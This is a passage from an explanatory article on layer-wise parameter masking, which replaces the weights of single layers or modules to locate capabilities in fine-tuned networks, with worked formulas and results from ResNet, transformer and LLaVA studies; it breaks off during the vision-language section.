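# Layer-wise parameter masking: locating capabilities in fine-tuned neural networks by replacing weights

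## What is layer-wise parameter masking?

Layer-wise parameter masking is an experimental technique in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A researcher replaces the weights of one layer in a trained network, or of one module within a layer, and tests the altered network on a task without training it further. Researchers usually interpret a large drop in the score as a sign that the network relied on that layer or module for the task. Repeating the test for every layer shows roughly where a capability is located.

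Researchers use several names for this operation. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) used "re-initialization" for resetting single layers of image classifiers to their values from before training. The term "masking out" comes from *Bring Reason to Vision*, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) swapped weights between a model that handles images and the language model it was built on. Other groups call the operation reversion, rewinding or grafting.

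### Weights, layers and modules

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Most of them are in matrices, and training sets their values.

Most models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (word fragments for text, small patches for an image) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) module transforms each token's vector separately.

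Neither module overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. If *h* with index *l* − 1 is the stream that enters layer *l*, the layer computes

$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$

$$h_l = h'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_l))$$

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this form in *Weight Patching*. "Norm" is layer normalisation, which has a few weights and rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range before they enter a module. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that unrolling these equations shows that the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of all module outputs up to that point.

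Masking works as an experiment because of this additive structure. A network with one ruined module still runs, because the stream still carries the other modules' outputs. But later modules also read the stream, so a swap in layer 5 changes the input of every layer above it, and the final score reflects the effects on those layers too.

The attention module contains four projection matrices. The query and key matrices together set how strongly each token draws on each other token, the value matrix determines what passes between them, and the output matrix writes the result back into the stream. The module has several heads, which run in parallel, each with its own slice of these matrices. A classic MLP has two matrices. The first expands the vector to a much larger size, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and the second shrinks it again. Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a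 gated MLP with three matrices, which Sun and colleagues label gate, up and down.

### Fine-tuning as a change of weights

Fine-tuning takes a finished model and continues its training on a narrower set of examples, such as instructions with good answers or images with questions about them. The architecture stays the same, so every weight in the new model has a counterpart in the old one. Subtracting one from the other gives the weight change:

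$$\Delta\theta = \theta^{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta^{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, "ft" for the fine-tuned model and "ref" for the reference model, normally the model before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two models' weights a task vector, and *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) calls it a fine-tuning delta.

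The size of the weight change is easy to compute for each layer. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) subtract the base model's four attention projection matrices from those of the fine-tuned model, square the differences, and take the square root of their sum. Masking is used to find out how the change affected the model's performance, which this distance doesn't measure.

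### The masked model and the drop

Let *m* be a module in layer *l*. The masked model has fine-tuned weights everywhere except in that module, which takes replacement values *r*:

$$\theta^{(l,m)}_{k,n} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } (k,n) = (l,m) \\ \theta^{\mathrm{ft}}_{k,n} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The indices *k* and *n* run over all layers and modules. The replacement *r* can be the reference model's weights for the same module (reference replacement) or uninformative values, such as zeros, a constant or random numbers (destructive replacement).

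For reference replacement there is a more compact notation, which Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, take over from earlier work:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta^{\mathrm{ref}} + \gamma \circ (\theta^{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta^{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The mask γ contains a zero or a one for each weight, and the small circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. A one keeps the fine-tuned value, and a zero restores the reference model's value. Masking a module means setting γ to zero for that module's weights and to one everywhere else. Swapping the zeros and ones gives the insertion test, which puts a single fine-tuned module into an otherwise unchanged reference model.

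If *S* is the score on some test, the drop for module *m* in layer *l* is

$$D_{l,m} = S(\theta^{\mathrm{ft}}) - S(\theta^{(l,m)})$$

A negative drop means the network did better after the swap. For measures where lower is better, such as prediction loss, the subtraction runs the other way.

A raw drop is hard to compare across tasks, because fine-tuning may have added forty points on one test and five on another. The normalised drop therefore divides by the gap between the fine-tuned and reference scores:

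$$\hat D_{l,m} = \frac{S(\theta^{\mathrm{ft}}) - S(\theta^{(l,m)})}{S(\theta^{\mathrm{ft}}) - S(\theta^{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 50, the reference model 30 and the masked model 44. Masking lowers the score by 50 − 44 = 6, and the gap between the fine-tuned and reference models is 50 − 30 = 20, so the normalised drop is 6 / 20 = 0.3. Undoing fine-tuning in this one module removed 30% of the gain from fine-tuning.

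Experiments by Liao and colleagues show how much it can matter to divide the drop in accuracy by the gain from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the last six layers of two image-recognition models from the CLIP family, which match pictures to text, and then restored the MLP weights in all six layers to their values before fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by 12.7 percentage points for the larger model on a test of aircraft types, and by 12.4 for the smaller model on a test of flower species. Fine-tuning had raised aircraft accuracy from 31.1 to 74.3 per cent and flower accuracy from 69.7 to 97.4, so these similar drops become about 0.29 and 0.45 when normalised.

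Dividing by the gap makes the normalised drop unreliable when the gap is small. If the gap is one point, a two-point drop becomes a normalised drop of 2.0, even though ordinary test noise can produce a two-point drop. Barez and colleagues raise the same objection to a closely related score for activation patching, whose denominator can come close to zero and whose values can fall below 0 or far above 1. Reports should therefore give the raw drop alongside the normalised one.

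The gap is also a poor measure for destructive replacement, because replacing weights with zeros or random numbers does not move the module towards the reference model. Barez and colleagues instead measure necessity by the share of the original score that is lost. In the example above, that share would be 6 / 50, or 0.12.

### Running the experiment

The procedure is short, and most of the judgement goes into its first four steps.

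1. Choose the model pair. The two models need the same architecture, so that each matrix has a counterpart of the same shape. Zhao and colleagues picked published pairs of Mistral and OLMo2 models that differ by supervised fine-tuning alone, to keep the effects of other training methods out of the comparison. (Destructive replacement needs only one model.)
2. Choose the unit: a whole layer, an attention or MLP module, a single projection matrix, or a block of neighbouring layers.
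3. Choose the replacement.
4. Choose the tests. At least one should measure the capability of interest and another something different, or there is no way to tell a specific loss from general damage.
5. Score the unmasked fine-tuned model and the reference model.
6. Swap the weights of one unit and score the network again, with no retraining.
7. Put the fine-tuned weights back, move to the next unit and repeat.
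8. Plot the drop against depth, with one curve for each test and type of module.

A description of masking needs to specify exactly which parameters were replaced, because two papers that both report "masking attention" may have replaced different sets of numbers. Zhang and colleagues reset whole blocks of their larger image networks, whereas *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) resets each module inside a block separately. The description also needs to cover biases (constants that a module adds after multiplying). When Liao and colleagues restored the value and output matrices of their attention modules, they also restored the value biases but left the output bias fine-tuned. Sun and colleagues, who work with single attention heads, swap only the query and output slices, because in some models several heads share the same keys and values.

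For example, in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) continued training gemma-3-4b, a small Google language model, on text in 32 languages. They then restored six neighbouring layers to their original weights, kept the new weights everywhere else, tested the model, and repeated this with six-layer windows at other depths. Using the same width each time makes the depths easier to compare. An earlier pass had used groups of 9, 19 and 6 layers, and a group of 19 may have a larger effect simply because it contains more weights. They tested reading comprehension, scored in percentage points, and translation, scored with ChrF, which counts character sequences shared with a human translation. The table shows drops in score, so a negative number is a gain.

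| Layers restored (counting from 0) | Drop in reading comprehension | Drop in translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −2.2 | −0.26 |
| 5–10 | −4.1 | −0.75 |
| 10–15 | −5.9 | 3.47 |
| 24–29 | 0.3 | 4.28 |
| 27–32 | −0.4 | 18.50 |
| 28–33 | −0.7 | 8.00 |

Restoring old weights improved reading comprehension because it repaired part of the damage from the extra training, which had lowered accuracy in the Slavic languages from 71.9 to 61.9 per cent. Restoring layers 10–15 gave the largest repair and lowered the translation score by about 3.5 points. Restoring layers 27–32 hardly affected comprehension but lowered the translation score by 18.5 points. With only one of these tests, either pattern would have looked like a general property of the layers. The normalised drop is awkward to read in the comprehension column because the fine-tuned model scores below the reference, so the gap is negative and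 a gain appears as a positive fraction.

Ahuja and Blevins restore each window before moving to the next. The alternative is cumulative replacement, in which earlier swaps stay in place as the researcher adds more. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses both designs, under the names independent and cascading randomisation, to check whether pictures that explain a classifier's decisions depend on its weights at all. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) includes the same two tests, with the cascade running from the top layer down.

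The two designs yield different numbers. Replacing one unit at a time shows what each contributes while all the others remain fine-tuned. A cumulative curve starts at the fine-tuned score and, under reference replacement, ends at the reference score once every weight has been replaced. The change at each step depends on what the researcher has already replaced. If two layers do the same job, replacing either alone may not lower the score, while in a cumulative run the entire drop appears when the second is replaced. Papers are not always clear about which design they use. Chen and colleagues write of masking "progressively", layer by layer, which could describe either, though their figure captions suggest one layer at a time.

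### Activation patching, pruning and hidden inputs

Activation patching is the method most similar to masking, but it replaces activations, the values a network computes as it runs, instead of weights. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the standard procedure with a pair of prompts in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one module's output with the saved version. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that output carried information about the landmark.

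Patching therefore replaces the result of a calculation on one input, while masking changes the calculation itself on every input. Nief and colleagues argue that this makes weight swaps better suited to studying fine-tuning. Overwriting an activation also erases whatever earlier layers had sent through that point, so the experimenter cannot tell whether a module retrieved a fact or passed it along. Sun and colleagues similarly worry that a module can look decisive in a patching experiment because it collects and amplifies signals from earlier layers, even though the capability lies in other modules' weights. Masking leaves the incoming stream intact, but the restored old weights then process a stream produced by fine-tuned layers, a combination that neither model was trained with.

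Pruning also removes or blanks out parts of a network, but it aims to make the model smaller or faster, and it often includes retraining. In one experiment in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020), the researchers fine-tuned a language model, dropped some of its layers and fine-tuned the shorter model again. During the second round, the remaining layers can learn to do what the dropped layers did, so the final score measures how well the network can learn to work without those layers rather than how much it was using them, which is what masking measures.

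Hiding part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of an image, does not change any weights. It is an input-attribution method. Barez and colleagues describe such methods as tracing the influence of inputs on outputs rather than internal mechanisms.

### What fine-tuning added, and what the network needs

What a drop in performance shows depends on the replacement weights. Restoring the reference model's weights tests what fine-tuning added to a module, while substituting zeros or noise tests more broadly what the network needs from that module at all. Chen and colleagues call these the module's relative and absolute impact.

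Reference replacement and random replacement can give very different results for the same layer. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned only the last six layers of their image models and left the earlier ones frozen. A frozen layer's fine-tuned and reference weights are identical, so reference replacement causes no drop in performance. Replacing the same weights with random numbers corrupts the input to every later layer.

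## What can replace a layer's weights, and what does each replacement do?

For each common replacement, the table shows what the module then adds to the residual stream and what a large drop indicates.

| Replacement | What the module adds to the stream | What a large drop indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Reference weights | The old weights' response to the fine-tuned stream | The network relies on what fine-tuning changed here |
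| The layer's own initial values | The output of an untrained layer that the other layers trained alongside | Training had to move these weights |
| Fresh random values | The output of an untrained layer that played no part in training | The network cannot tolerate noise from this layer |
| Zeros | Nothing, apart from any biases left in place | The network needs the module's output |
| A constant | The same number in every coordinate | Much the same as for zeros, if the number is small |
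| Skipping the layer | Nothing from attention or the MLP | The network needs the two modules' combined output |

### Reference weights

Reference replacement is usually the mildest option, because the old weights come from a working model. *Represented but misread* (2026) restored base-model modules in the early layers of two post-trained language models, Apertus and OLMo 2, and measured how well the hybrids could discriminate between items. In the first eight layers of Apertus, restoring the attention modules raised the discrimination score by 0.17, restoring the MLPs raised it by 0.18, and restoring both raised it by 0.59. These gains are negative drops, because the old weights repaired something post-training had damaged. The joint gain is well above the sum of the separate ones (0.35), although the confidence intervals are wide and the one for attention includes zero.

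Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) provide some evidence about why such hybrids work in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it twice on the same new task. They then tested networks with weights at points along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Performance stayed level. When they trained two networks from random weights, performance collapsed in the middle of the line, even if both had started from the same random values. They concluded that fine-tuned models stay in the same basin as the pre-trained model, a region of weight space where the loss is low throughout.

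That makes a mixture of old and new weights more likely to work, but doesn't guarantee it. Moving along the straight line changes every layer together, while masking returns one layer fully to its old weights and leaves the others unchanged.

### The layer's initial values and fresh random values

Zhang and colleagues introduced the whole-layer test using two kinds of random weights. They saved a copy of each network before training (checkpoint 0) and after each epoch, or pass through the training data. After training, they re-initialised a layer by loading its weights from checkpoint 0, or re-randomised it by drawing new values from the same distribution as the initial ones. Neither set of weights contains any information about the training data, but the other layers began training alongside the checkpoint 0 weights and had never received signals from the newly drawn ones.

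Zhang and colleagues called a layer "ambient" if resetting it caused a negligible rise in test error, and "critical" otherwise. (The 2022 journal version uses "robust" instead of "ambient".) They set no numerical threshold for "negligible" because they judged the contrast in their results too sharp to need one.

The simplest network tested classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had three hidden layers of 256 units, an output layer, and no skip connections, which are paths that carry a signal around a layer unchanged. Re-randomising any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. Re-initialising the first layer also reduced accuracy severely, but re-initialising any other layer had almost no effect. Each later layer could therefore work with random weights, as long as they were the ones it had at the start of training.

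A likely explanation is that the later layers acted as fixed random projections that mixed their inputs arbitrarily, and the first layer learned to supply inputs for which that mixing gave the right answer. Newly drawn weights mix the inputs differently, so the layers above cannot use the result.

How far a layer's weights moved during training was a poor predictor of whether the layer was critical. Zhang and colleagues measured this movement as a normalised overall distance and as the largest change in any single weight. In the MNIST network, neither measure was obviously related to the damage from resetting a layer. In VGG16, a larger image network, the overall distance did track the damage, but the largest single change did not, because some upper layers contained weights that had moved a long way and were still harmless to reset.

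### Width, task difficulty and skip connections

Layers are easier to reset when a network has spare capacity. When Zhang and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their MNIST networks, re-initialising any layer but the first did less damage on average. They found a weaker version of the same trend on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs that also has ten classes but is harder to classify. So whether a layer is ambient depends on both the network and the task, and the same layer may be needed in a narrower network or for a harder task.

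They next tested two families of convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. In VGG networks, which have no skip connections, the critical layers were again near the input. In ResNets, which are built from residual blocks, the critical blocks were spread through the network. The blocks are grouped into stages. Most blocks add their output to an unchanged copy of their input, much as transformer modules do, but the first block of each stage changes the size of the signal, so its skip path has to transform the input as well. Each stage behaved rather like a small VGG network.

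Skip connections also reduced the difference between the two kinds of reset. Residual blocks that were robust to re-initialisation were also robust to re-randomisation, whereas the final classification layer was robust only to re-initialisation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the input copied through the skip connection is large compared with what the random weights add. On ImageNet, many of these blocks became sensitive in smaller networks such as ResNet18.

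The next table gives error rates in per cent. The second row shows the mean and standard deviation from resetting one block at a time, across all blocks except the first in each stage. The last two rows are for new networks trained with all of those blocks frozen at their initial values, or absent.

| Version of the network | CIFAR10, ResNet50 | CIFAR10, ResNet101 | CIFAR10, ResNet152 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, ResNet101 | ImageNet, ResNet152 |
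|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 8.40 | 8.53 | 8.54 | 34.74 | 32.78 | 31.74 |
| One block re-initialised | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 33.84 ± 2.10 | 32.42 ± 1.55 |
| Blocks frozen | 11.74 | 9.21 | 9.17 | 44.36 | 36.03 | 35.75 |
| Blocks removed | 9.23 | 9.23 | 9.23 | 41.50 | 41.50 | 41.50 |

In the 152-layer network, re-initialising one block costs 0.2 points on CIFAR10 and 0.7 on ImageNet. The cost is higher in ResNet50, which has fewer blocks to share the work, and the large standard deviation on ImageNet means that some of its blocks matter far more than the average suggests. (The last row repeats one number per dataset because the three networks differ only in how many blocks each stage has. Without the extra blocks they are the same network.)

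The last two rows also help separate two things a reset might measure: whether the task needs a layer at all, and whether it needs that layer's trained weights. On CIFAR10, a network trained without the extra blocks does about as well as the full one, so the task hardly needs them. On ImageNet, removing them adds almost ten points of error to ResNet152, while freezing them at random values adds only four. Blocks with random weights are evidently still useful there, as long as the rest of the network can adapt to them during training.

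### Resetting several layers at once

Re-initialising several layers together can seriously harm a network even when re-initialising each one alone is harmless. Zhang and colleagues showed this on MNIST with a network of five hidden layers and an output layer. They could re-initialise any one of the five layers after the first without much harm, but re-initialising all five at once badly damaged the network. Re-initialising two layers out of every three was slightly less harmful. When they re-initialised every other layer, about half of the network could return to its initial values without much loss.

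ResNets on CIFAR10 behaved similarly. When the researchers re-initialised every block except the first in each stage, ResNet18 withstood it fairly well but the deeper networks did not. Resetting alternate blocks again did much less damage. A trained layer between two reset ones seems to limit the damage.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many scattered resets a network can tolerate. They built a ResNet with four stages of four blocks and, for each test, randomized the weights of one randomly chosen block in one or more stages. The intact network classified 90.1 per cent of CIFAR10 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 89.6 per cent with one randomized block in a single stage, and to 88.2 per cent with one in every stage, a quarter of all the blocks.

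Single-layer drops therefore don't add up to the effect of a joint reset, and small drops across many layers aren't evidence that the layers are dispensable as a group. Damage from a joint reset also doesn't prove that the group holds something irreplaceable. The frozen networks in the table have as many untrained blocks as the jointly reset ones, but their error is much lower because their remaining layers trained with those blocks in place. Much of the harm from a joint reset must come from the mismatch between reset and trained layers.

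### Earlier checkpoints and other training methods

Resetting a layer to an earlier point in training doesn't always do more harm than resetting it to a later one. Most of the networks above had neither batch normalisation, which rescales signals during training, nor weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with both. The layers still divided into ambient and critical, but for many of them, restoring the weights from the end of the first epoch did more harm than restoring the untrained weights. On CIFAR10, some of these layers were further from their initial weights after one epoch than at the end of training, which may explain the result. On ImageNet, that relation was unclear.

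The training method also affects which layers are critical. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) re-randomised individual layers in fifty ResNet-50 models trained on the same images with different procedures. They measured the cosine distance between each model's class probabilities before and after the reset, averaged over 10,000 images. Unlike accuracy, this measure also changes when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

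No layer was dispensable in all fifty models. One convolution late in the third stage averaged 36 per cent criticality but reached 95 per cent in a model trained with PixMix, a method that blends training images with other pictures. The first convolution and the final classifier were critical in every model. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, made the early stages more critical, while several self-supervised methods left many layers in the last three stages nearly irrelevant. A map of critical layers from one model may therefore be wrong for another with the same architecture.

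Gavrikov and colleagues also found that the result can depend heavily on which random values the experimenter draws. Although they averaged three draws, the standard error reached 45 per cent for a few layers in certain models. A single re-randomisation is therefore weak evidence about such a layer. Re-initialisation and zeroing avoid this problem because each gives the same weights every time.

Researchers can also use the same reset to compare tasks. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, re-initialised layers in networks that steer simulated robot arms towards a target. They kept the networks' capacity similar and varied the task's difficulty, for instance by randomly changing the scene's colours and textures. They concluded that the agents trained with these random visuals needed to learn more in their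 layers.

### Module criticality: going only part of the way back

A full reset gives one number for the far end of a path and no information about the points in between. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi move one module gradually from its trained weights towards its initial ones, and add random noise at each point. For module *i*, the weights on the straight line between the two are

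$$\theta_i^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^{0} + \alpha\,\theta_i^{F}$$

where θ⁰ holds the initial weights, θ^F the trained weights, and α runs from 1 (fully trained) to 0 (fully reset). The criticality of the module is

$$\mu_{i,\epsilon} = \min_{0 \le \alpha,\,\sigma \le 1} \left\{ \frac{\alpha^2\, \lVert \theta_i^{F} - \theta_i^{0} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} \;:\; \text{average training error with noise } \sigma \text{ is at most } \epsilon \right\}$$

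The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Criticality is the smallest value that any combination of α and σ gives while the error stays under a chosen limit ε and every other module keeps its trained weights. A module has low criticality if its weights can move most of the way back to their initial values (small α) and still tolerate a lot of noise there (large σ). This is usually pictured as a wide valley in the loss, leading from the module's final weights back towards its initial ones.

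Suppose two modules have both moved a distance of 10 during training. The first still works at α = 0.2 with noise of 0.1, which gives a criticality of 0.04 × 100 / 0.01 = 400. The second works only down to α = 0.9 with noise of 0.05, which gives 0.81 × 100 / 0.0025 = 32,400, about 80 times as high. Chatterji and colleagues likewise found in experiments on ResNet18 that neither the distance from initialisation nor the spectrum of the weight matrix (roughly, how strongly it stretches different inputs) separated critical modules from the others.

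They mainly wanted to explain why some architectures generalise better, meaning that their error on new images stays close to their training error. They added up the criticality of all modules in each of nine networks and ranked the networks by the total. On CIFAR10, this put 28 of the 36 pairs in the right order, a rank correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the best rival measure. On CIFAR100, a version with a hundred classes, the correlation was again 0.55 and the best rival reached 0.33.

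It isn't clear how far this extends to networks that differ in training rather than architecture. Gavrikov and colleagues found that higher average criticality went with lower ImageNet accuracy across fifty models (correlation −0.46), but the correlation weakened to −0.17 when they excluded the adversarially trained models. They used full random resets and test accuracy, so this is only an indirect check on the earlier result.

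Neyshabur and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning. Their main example was an ImageNet model fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The "initial" weights of a module are now the pre-trained ones, so fully resetting a module is a reference replacement. The pattern across modules resembled that of ordinary training, except that the final layer became critical, which is unsurprising because that layer has to assign the new labels.

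They changed the gradual version in three ways: they followed the actual course of training as well as the straight line, started from the checkpoint with the best validation score instead of the last one, and scaled the noise to the size of the weights. The valleys became narrower from the input towards the output. They take this to mean that early layers hold general features that the new task can reuse, while later layers are more specialised. But a narrow valley also indicates sensitivity to noise, and a module can be sensitive without having learned much during fine-tuning, so the full reset and the width of the valley are worth reporting separately.

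### Zeros and skipped layers

Setting all the weights and biases of a module to zero makes its output zero, so the stream passes by unchanged. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, did this to the attention and MLP modules of one layer at a time in Llama and Qwen language models. They write the result as a normalised copy of the incoming stream. In these models, though, normalisation is applied only to the copy that enters each module, as in the equations for *h* given earlier, and what leaves the zeroed layer is exactly what entered it:

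$$h_l = h_{l-1} + 0 + 0 = h_{l-1}$$

Zeroing a whole layer then has the same effect as skipping it. The effects differ in post-norm networks, which normalise the stream itself after each addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes such a case in a chess-playing network. The researchers set module outputs to zero but kept the normalisation steps, so the stream still changed as it passed through those layers. Removing the layers altogether would have sent a different signal to the output.

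The effect of zeroing part of a module can depend on which matrix is zeroed. In a gated MLP, zeroing any one of the three matrices makes the module's output zero, because the gate and up outputs are multiplied together and the product passes through the down matrix. In attention, zeroing the value or output matrix has the same effect if there are no biases. Zeroing the query or key matrix makes all the attention scores equal, so the module still writes to the residual stream, but each token receives a plain average of the tokens it can see. A small drop in performance after zeroing the query matrix may only show that averaging was good enough.

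Many networks keep working without one of their layers. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, 2021) reports that vision transformers tolerate the removal of almost any single layer. The paper also finds that later layers have very similar activations but are still important for classification, which is consistent with the ResNet results on joint resets.

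Zeroing a module may remove a large part of its output that is constant across inputs and that later layers have come to depend on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average over a reference set and its variation around that average. Zeroing removes both, while replacing the output with its average removes only the variation, and so tests whether the network needs the head's response to the particular input. Dai and colleagues recommend the average for a similar reason when they freeze the memory of their robot controllers. Zeros could shift later inputs far outside their normal range, and that shift would then cause the drop in performance.

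The average isn't always available. *Thinking Sparks!* used zeros for mathematical reasoning because prompts differ so much in length, meaning and stage of reasoning that, in its view, there was no faithful reference set to average over. It presents the result as a test of switching a group of heads off completely, and doesn't claim that zero is the only correct replacement.

A layer's weights can also be scaled down or replaced with weights from nearby layers. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) replaces nine layers at once with zeros, a copy of the nearest retained layer, a blend of several neighbours, or the original weights multiplied by a factor between 0 and 0.9. If that factor applies to all three matrices of a gated MLP, the output is multiplied by roughly the cube of the factor, so halving the weights leaves about an eighth of the output.

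### A constant: the 1/N replacement

Chen and colleagues, in their study of a vision-language model, set every weight in a module to 1/N, where N is the first dimension of the matrix. They call this a uniform distribution and write that it "introduces significant noise". But every weight has the same fixed value, and nothing about the replacement is random. If a matrix *W* has 1/N in every position, then each coordinate of its output is

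$$(Wx)_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i = \frac{s}{N}$$

where *s* is the sum of the input's coordinates. All output coordinates are equal, whatever the input. The matrix has rank one, meaning that every possible output lies along a single line, and the only fact about the input that gets through is its sum.

The following estimate of the size of a whole MLP module's output under this replacement is a new calculation, not a published result. It uses the dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the size in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In this model, the stream has 4,096 coordinates and the MLP expands it to 14,336. The estimate assumes that the 4,096 inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Standard software stores a matrix's output dimension first, so N is 14,336 for the gate and up matrices and 4,096 for the down matrix.

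1. The sum *s* of 4,096 such inputs has a typical size of √4,096 = 64.
2. Every output of the gate and up matrices is *u* = *s* / 14,336, with a typical size of 64 / 14,336 ≈ 0.0045.
3. The gate output passes through a nonlinear function called SiLU, which for values this close to zero roughly halves them. Multiplying by the up output gives *u*²/2, on average about 0.00001.
4. The down matrix adds up 14,336 copies of this number and divides by 4,096, which multiplies it by 3.5. The result is about 0.000035.

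$$y_j \approx \frac{14{,}336}{4{,}096}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{64}{14{,}336}\right)^2 \approx 0.000035$$

The module thus adds roughly 0.00004 to coordinates with a typical size of 1, which in practice is close to zeroing. A drop under the 1/N replacement therefore mostly reflects the loss of the MLP's normal output, and very little of it should come from interference. Under the same assumptions, independent, normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice at the start of training, give an output of about 2.4 per coordinate, some 70,000 times as large.

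Real inputs will not satisfy these assumptions exactly. The estimate is most sensitive to the assumption of zero mean, because a small shared offset adds up over 4,096 coordinates. The output would be about 0.0015 if the inputs had a mean of 0.1, and about 0.16 if they had a mean of 1. The normalisation step before the module also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Because the output depends on the square of the sum, halving every scale would divide the output by four. The storage convention makes less difference. If N is the input dimension of each matrix, the estimate rises to 0.00012.

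The same constant has a larger effect in attention. The value matrix in this model has 1,024 outputs, each equal to *s* / 1,024, or about 0.06. Attention has no second small factor like the one in the gated MLP, and the output matrix passes the value on at the same size. The attention weights are almost equal, so the module averages over the tokens it can see. With 100 independent tokens, this gives an output of about 0.006 per coordinate, still well over a hundred times the MLP's figure. Later modules receive this offset because Llama's normalisation does not subtract the mean. In a network whose normalisation does, the next normalisation would remove an equal shift in every coordinate. Under the 1/N replacement, a difference between the attention and MLP curves could therefore partly reflect how much the constant itself adds in each case. Running the same test with zeros would show whether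 it does.

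## What did masking find about perception and reasoning in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2025) used masking to find out which layers of such a model handle perception and which handle reasoning. They studied LLaVA-NeXT 8B ("LLaVA" from here on), which has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called a projector converts those vectors into input for a language model, and the language model processes them together with the question and writes the answer.

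LLaVA's language model started as Llama 3 8B, a text-only model with 32 layers. Further training on images and instructions changed its weights. Masking covered only the language model, because LLaVA's vision encoder and projector have no counterpart in Llama. The results about "perception" therefore concern how the language model uses visual information after the encoder has processed the image.

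### Merging LLaVA with a mathematics model

LLaVA is weak at mathematics, so Chen and colleagues also made a version that is better at it. They merged its language model with Dart-Math, a copy of Llama 3 fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Linear merging needs no training. It adds a weighted sum of the two weight changes to the weights of the shared starting model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_{\mathrm{Llama}} + \lambda(\theta_{\mathrm{LLaVA}} - \theta_{\mathrm{Llama}}) + (1-\lambda)(\theta_{\mathrm{Dart}} - \theta_{\mathrm{Llama}})$$

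Because the two weightings add up to one, the Llama terms cancel and the merged model is a plain weighted average:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{LLaVA}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{Dart}}$$

They set λ to 0.9, so the merged model is nine parts LLaVA to one part Dart-Math. They chose this value over 0.8 and 0.85 based on scores on MathVista, the test they also used for masking. Choosing it this way may slightly inflate the merged model's MathVista score.

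The formula also implies that the merged model's weights differ from LLaVA's by exactly 0.1 × (θ_Dart − θ_LLaVA). Restoring LLaVA's weights in one module therefore removes a tenth of what mathematics training changed in that module and puts back the tenth of LLaVA's visual training that merging had taken out.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for Dart-Prop, the variant of Dart-Math for which the merge was tuned. MathVerse, the other test, has several versions of each problem, some with more of the information in the text and others with more in the image.

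| Test | LLaVA | Merged model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, general questions | 51.7 | 48.7 | −3.0 |
| MathVista, mathematical questions | 25.4 | 28.9 | +3.5 |
| MathVista, all questions | 37.4 | 38.0 | +0.6 |
| MathVerse, mostly text | 25.9 | 30.7 | +4.8 |
| MathVerse, question inside the image | 16.0 | 17.4 | +1.4 |

The gain on mathematical questions was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The merged model's answers to geometry and algebra problems were also more than two and a half times as long as LLaVA's, while its answers to questions about figures and everyday images were about the same length. Chen and colleagues conclude that merging mainly improved chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

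### General and mathematical questions

Chen and colleagues divided the MathVista questions into general and mathematical ones. They assumed that general questions mainly test perception and knowledge, and that mathematical questions test perception and reasoning. Even if they are right, the two curves cannot fully separate these abilities, because both kinds of question need perception.

The general questions also involve more reasoning than their name suggests. For *MathVista*, Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) filtered 19 existing collections of questions about images for numerical answers and words about quantity, which left 4,949 questions. Three annotators then judged whether each one required mathematical reasoning, and a majority vote decided. A general question might ask for a count or a comparison in a photograph, so a drop in score on these questions could come from worse counting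 or worse vision.

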